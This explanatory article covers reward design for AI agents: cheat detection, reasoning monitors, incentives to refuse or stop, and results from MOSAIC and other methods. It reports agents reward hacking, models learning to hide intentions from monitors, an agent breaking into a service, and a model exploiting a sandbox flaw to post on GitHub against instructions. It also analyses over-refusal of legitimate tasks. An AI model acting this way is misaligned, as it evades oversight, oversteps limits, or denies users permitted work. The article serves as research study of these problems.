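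Designers can also inspect some rollouts more closely than others. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of rollouts and the automatic detector catches a tenth of these, leaving undetected cheats in 18% of all rollouts. If the agent honestly solves a task in 60% of its other attempts, about 27% of the apparent successes are cheats. If it honestly solves the task in only 5%, the share is about 82%. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find about three times as many violations by checking unexpected successes on hard tasks instead of successes on easy ones. Cheating also increases the agent's reward most on hard tasks.

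Monitors can also look for evidence in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in this reasoning. A monitor that relies on these rationales would miss the other 28%, and even when a model gives one, it often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Penalising a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be inadvertently teaching models to evade monitors.

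Since the incident, OpenAI's policy has been to monitor reasoning and tool use during reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. The monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the responding teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This allows a monitor's verdict to stop a run without becoming part of the reward. OpenAI calculates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

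The company is also adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify in its published plan whether these models will score the reasoning or only the actions. If they score only the actions, the reasoning remains more useful as independent evidence, but the penalty will again miss any violation that isn't visible in the recorded actions.

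## Rewarding agents for refusing or stopping

The best rollout in the disk example frees the space without touching the backups, but in other tasks the best rollout leaves the work undone. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete customers' backups to hide a billing error. If the agent refuses, a check for whether the files are gone returns v = 0, the same as for a failed attempt. The safety cost is c = 0, the best possible value, but an agent that does nothing gets that value on every task. The plan-quality score q could be high or low, because one rater may treat the refusal as good judgement and another may mark it down for containing no plan. The models tested in Plan-RewardBench varied widely in how well they judged refusals.

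### When refusing everything earns the most

Suppose the reward only penalises violations, with R = −λc and λ = 2, and an honest attempt at an ordinary task accidentally destroys a backup in 5% of rollouts. An attempt then earns −0.1 on average and a refusal earns 0, so the best policy is to refuse every request immediately, including harmless ones. Making the agent more careful doesn't change this as long as some risk remains. Researchers call the refusal of legitimate requests over-refusal.

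A reward of 1 for each completed task corrects the incentive. If the agent completes 60% of its attempts, an attempt earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In general, attempting a task beats refusing it only if

s > pλ,

where s is the chance of success and p the risk of a violation. With a 5% risk, refusal becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 12 on a task that the agent completes 60% of the time, but once λ exceeds 1 on a task that it completes 5% of the time. Over-refusal should therefore appear first on hard tasks.

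GRPO also makes the habit of refusing hard to reverse. If an agent refuses a harmless task in 95% of rollouts, about 66% of groups of eight contain only refusals and provide no learning signal, however large the reward for completing the task.

When the agent can't tell whether a request is harmful, the rewards determine how likely harm must be before it should refuse. Suppose refusing a harmful request and completing a harmless one each earn 1, complying with a harmful request earns −1, and refusing a harmless one earns 0. If the agent can complete every task, refusing earns more on average when the probability of harm is above one third. If complying with a harmful request earns −10 instead, this threshold falls to about 8%. If the reward for complying with a harmful request stays at −1 but refusing a harmless one also earns −1, the threshold rises to 50%.

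### Four reasons to stop

Refusals of harmful requests are the simplest to score, because the trainer can label each request before the rollout starts. The training set also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise, the disk agent could earn full reward by refusing whenever the word "backup" appears.

When a danger appears partway through a task, the reward for stopping should depend on when the agent stops. For example, the agent might open a folder called "cache" and find customer data inside. Stopping before it deletes anything should earn more than stopping afterwards, and a late stop shouldn't cancel the safety penalty. If a safe method remains, finishing the task should earn more than stopping. With rewards of 1 for safe completion, 0.3 for stopping in time, 0 for a harmless failure and −1 for a deletion, continuing has a higher expected reward than stopping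 only if the chance of finishing safely exceeds the chance of a deletion by more than 30 percentage points.

Reporting that a task is impossible should also earn some reward, but only if the report is true. If every such report earned 0.3, the agent would give up on any task it expected to solve in less than 30% of attempts. The trainer therefore needs some tasks that are known to be impossible, for instance because someone has removed a file they depend on. Rewarding true reports also weakens the incentive to cheat. With a 50% detection rate, the earlier formula required a penalty above 1 to make cheating worse than an honest failure that earned nothing. If an honest report earns 0.3, a penalty above 0.4 is enough.

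Asking for permission needs a small cost and someone to answer. Suppose the disk agent can delete an uninspected folder for an expected reward of 1 − pλ, or ask a user who approves the deletion only if the folder holds no backups. If the question costs k, asking earns 1 − p − k, so it is better when

p > k / (λ − 1).

With λ = 10 and k = 0.09, the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 1%. Without a penalty for asking, it would gain by asking about every deletion that carried any risk. If the training environment has no simulated user, the agent's questions get no reply, the task check records a failure, and the agent learns to stop asking.

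### MOSAIC's choice between acting and refusing

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research that makes refusal one of the agent's possible actions. At each turn, the agent writes a plan and may then write a separate safety check of matters such as sensitive data, changed permissions and irreversible effects. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its answer, or calls a refusal tool that records a reason and ends the rollout. The agent itself starts the safety check by writing an opening marker, and training affects how often it does so.

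The reward for a rollout is

R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len.

- r_align, from 0 to 3, comes from a language-model judge. The trainer runs each task four times, and the judge compares the rollouts in pairs. Each rollout gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
- r_fmt, from 0 to 2, rewards output that follows the required structure.
- p_len is max(0, (L − 400)/400) for a turn of L tokens, so a turn of 1,000 tokens costs 1.5.

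The formula contains no separate task check or safety cost, so the judge must weigh success against safety. The judge's instructions require the agent to refuse harmful tasks immediately, even if it could complete a safe version. They forbid the agent from refusing harmless tasks, even when tool errors make completion impossible. In doubtful cases, the judge should favor helping over refusing. An agent that can't complete a harmless task because of tool errors can still explain the problem in its final answer, but the instructions don't ensure that this scores higher than continuing to make futile attempts.

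Comparing rollouts can capture differences that scoring each one as appropriate or inappropriate can miss. If one agent obeys a malicious instruction and then stops, and another refuses at the start, a judge can rank the second higher even if both rollouts end in refusal. But the four scores always add up to 6 if the judge's verdicts are consistent, so even when all four rollouts break a rule, the least harmful earns up to 3. The other reward terms can also outweigh the judge's preference, since a badly formatted rollout that wins all its comparisons earns 3 and a well-formatted one that wins two earns 4.

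The judge also makes mistakes. In one training example, the user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. A refusal scored 2.0, while two rollouts that answered without using the available tools scored 1.0 and 0.5. In a training run that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the judge picked the first rollout in about 60% of comparisons. They randomise the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves individual comparisons noisy.

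### What MOSAIC changed

Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, and tested them on four other benchmarks. The table shows results from two of these. The first two columns of results come from AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs only in intent. The other three come from Agent Security Bench, which adds malicious instructions either to the user's prompt (direct injection) or to a tool's reply (indirect injection).

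| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Direct injections obeyed | Indirect injections obeyed | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
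| GPT-4o, not trained | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 76% → 21% | 67% → 27% | 89% → 93% |
| GPT-5, not trained | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 42% → 26% | 3% → 2% | 98% → 99% |

After training, the three open models behaved more alike, all refusing 87% to 89% of harmful tasks and 15% to 23% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5 became more cautious, and its average harm score on AgentHarm's harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 had refused far too often, so training made it more useful, but it also obeyed more injected instructions.

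The trained models resisted more injections by stopping work altogether. For direct injections, each trained model's rates of obeying and refusing add up to 100%, so the models almost never achieved the best outcome, which was to ignore the malicious instruction and finish the user's task. Stopping protects the user's data, but it lets anyone who can insert text into the agent's prompt prevent it from working.

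Qwen3's higher completion rate probably has little to do with safety. The benchmark counts a harmless task as finished when the agent gives a final answer without misusing a tool, and the untrained model often got stuck in long reasoning. Training cut the model's output on AgentHarm's harmless tasks from 1,172 to 262 tokens per turn, and the length penalty encouraged this shortening. The trained model wrote a safety check on only 0.1% of turns, so explicit checks can't explain its improvement.

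The safety check and the judge's comparison of rollouts seem to matter more for Qwen2.5. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the safety check but kept the refusal tool, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks, down from 87% with the full method. It refused 79% when the judge scored rollouts one at a time instead of comparing them. However, the model completed more of the harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench without the safety check (94%) and with the one-at-a-time judge (89%) than with the full method (84%).

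Agarwal and colleagues added only MOSAIC's structure and refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The rise from 0% refusals partly reflects measurement, because the original set-up had no refusal tool. They state that the change did not reduce usefulness, but this holds only on Agent Security Bench. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.80 before the change. Afterwards it refused 19% of them and scored 0.75 on the rest, which averages about 0.61 if refused tasks count as zero. By the same calculation, GPT-5 fell from 0.68 to 0.55.

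The method did little to help Qwen2.5 recognise when it couldn't proceed with a task. The Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard includes 200 tasks with a missing tool and 200 with missing information. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 17% to 18% on the missing-tool tasks (two more tasks) and from 12% to 14% on the missing-information tasks (four more). On ordinary multi-turn tasks, its accuracy rose from 21% to 28.5%.

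### Labelled requests and enforced constraints

A trainer can label each request in advance instead of relying on a judge for refusals. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots. The model reasons about the safety of a request before it answers, and a program recognises refusals by set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Apart from a reward for correct format, the scores are as follows.

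| Request | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +r_a | 0 |
| Harmless | −r_a | max(z, 0) |

Here r_a is a constant and z is a reward model's helpfulness score, normalised within a group of answers to the same prompt. Better-than-average answers earn extra and the rest earn 0 instead of a negative score, so a weak answer to a harmless request always scores higher than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 200 training steps substantially increased refusals of harmful prompts and reduced over-refusal.

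The scheme is lenient towards doubtful requests. If r_a is 1 and the average helpfulness reward is 0.4, which is about right for normally distributed scores, refusing has the higher expected reward only when the request is more than 58% likely to be harmful. A harmful answer loses the reward but incurs no penalty, whereas for an agent that can delete files, the designer would probably want harmful compliance to score well below 0. A label on the request also can't cover a danger that first appears in a tool's reply.

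*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar purpose but guides an existing model as it works, without any training. The model first writes three to five safety constraints for the task, such as "do not delete protected files", and then generates several candidate actions. Further prompts combine good candidates and alter poor ones, and GPT-4o selects the result that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the system stops.

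In simulated tool-use tasks, LCO cut GPT-4's rate of harmful side effects from 22.2% to 7.0%, while its helpfulness rating fell from 7.57 to 7.28. A competing defence reached the same 7.0% but cut helpfulness to 4.17, so the violation rate alone is not enough to judge a method. A GPT-4 model judged the violations, so it may have missed some of the same dangers as the GPT-4o selector. The halt is a rule outside the model and doesn't change the policy, so without LCO the agent would be as likely as before to try the forbidden action.

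### Whether training on success weakens refusals

If a model already refuses harmful requests, it might keep doing so when later training rewards only correct results. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that it does. Their theory treats a response as following one of several paths, r, each with its own chance of success g(r) and its own chance of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises reward gives each path the probability

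π*(r) = π_ref(r) · exp( g(r)/β ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, this reweighting leaves the share of safe responses unchanged.

Independence is plausible for maths problems, where no harmful shortcut leads to the right answer, but it fails in the disk example. Suppose the reckless path always succeeds, the cautious path succeeds 60% of the time, and the reference model takes the reckless path in 5% of rollouts and the cautious path in the rest. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the reckless path in 74% of rollouts. Cho and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the change in safety for such cases, but here the limit is 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

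They compared models before and after training on maths or coding, using about 1,400 harmful chat prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after training on verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training on worked examples. The table shows the results for the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails data set.

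| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
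| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements come from the maths model, which had few safeguards to lose. The instruction-tuned models, which had the most safeguards, all became slightly more harmful on these prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 58 more harmful responses per 1,000, but its results hardly changed on the four smaller collections. The evidence supports the claim that verifiable rewards do much less damage than supervised training, but it doesn't show that they do no damage.

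Training agents on success has had worse effects in the cases described earlier. Probing of outside systems increased during one of OpenAI's training runs, and Anthropic's model misbehaved in agent tasks after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Scoring only the final answer did not sufficiently discourage SafeSearch's agent from making unsafe queries.

These findings are compatible with those of Cho and colleagues, who studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on tasks where harmful behaviour earned no reward, and measured single chat responses. OpenAI and Anthropic studied how agents used tools when they could earn reward by crossing a boundary. Agarwal and colleagues point out that models that refuse a harmful chat prompt often comply when the same request arrives as a tool-use task, so a chat test can miss a loss of caution in agents. A direct test would measure how often one agent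 refuses harmful tool-use tasks before and after training on task success alone.

### OpenAI's agents at broken and impossible tasks

Training tasks can be impossible by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a training task that involved completing a spreadsheet using linked documents, but the environment blocked the agent's internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into a software service to reach the documents. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. Agents therefore need to learn when to stop, even if developers try to remove every broken task.

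OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, whereas a newer model trained for long tasks often kept trying. In one case, the user had told the newer model to post results only to Slack, but the instructions for a public benchmark called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the isolation and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had abandoned that step because they were less persistent and found no flaw, so their stopping may have had little to do with respect for the rules.

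OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts. Training the new model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. A monitor that reads the whole rollout can now also pause the session and prompt the user to decide whether to continue, so the agent doesn't have to choose to stop.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would train models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures. This should encourage an agent to report that it can't complete a task. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much reward such a report would get compared with a success, or how the trainer would distinguish an agent that couldn't complete the task from one that gave up too early.

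OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two evaluations of whether GPT-6 Astra stops when it should. The first begins just after an automatic reviewer rejects one of the agent's commands. The agent passes if it ends the rollout or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. The second uses the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, some of which may be unsolvable, and adds tempting targets outside the assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

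OpenAI attributes the improvement to several changes, including different pretraining and more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the reward. Even with the improvement, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though it received about half as many flags as Sol.

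The first evaluation passes both an agent that stops at once and one that finds a safe way to finish, so it can't detect over-refusal. In the second, Astra solved some tasks legitimately, which shows it hadn't simply learned to give up on hard problems. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often Astra abandons difficult tasks it could have completed.
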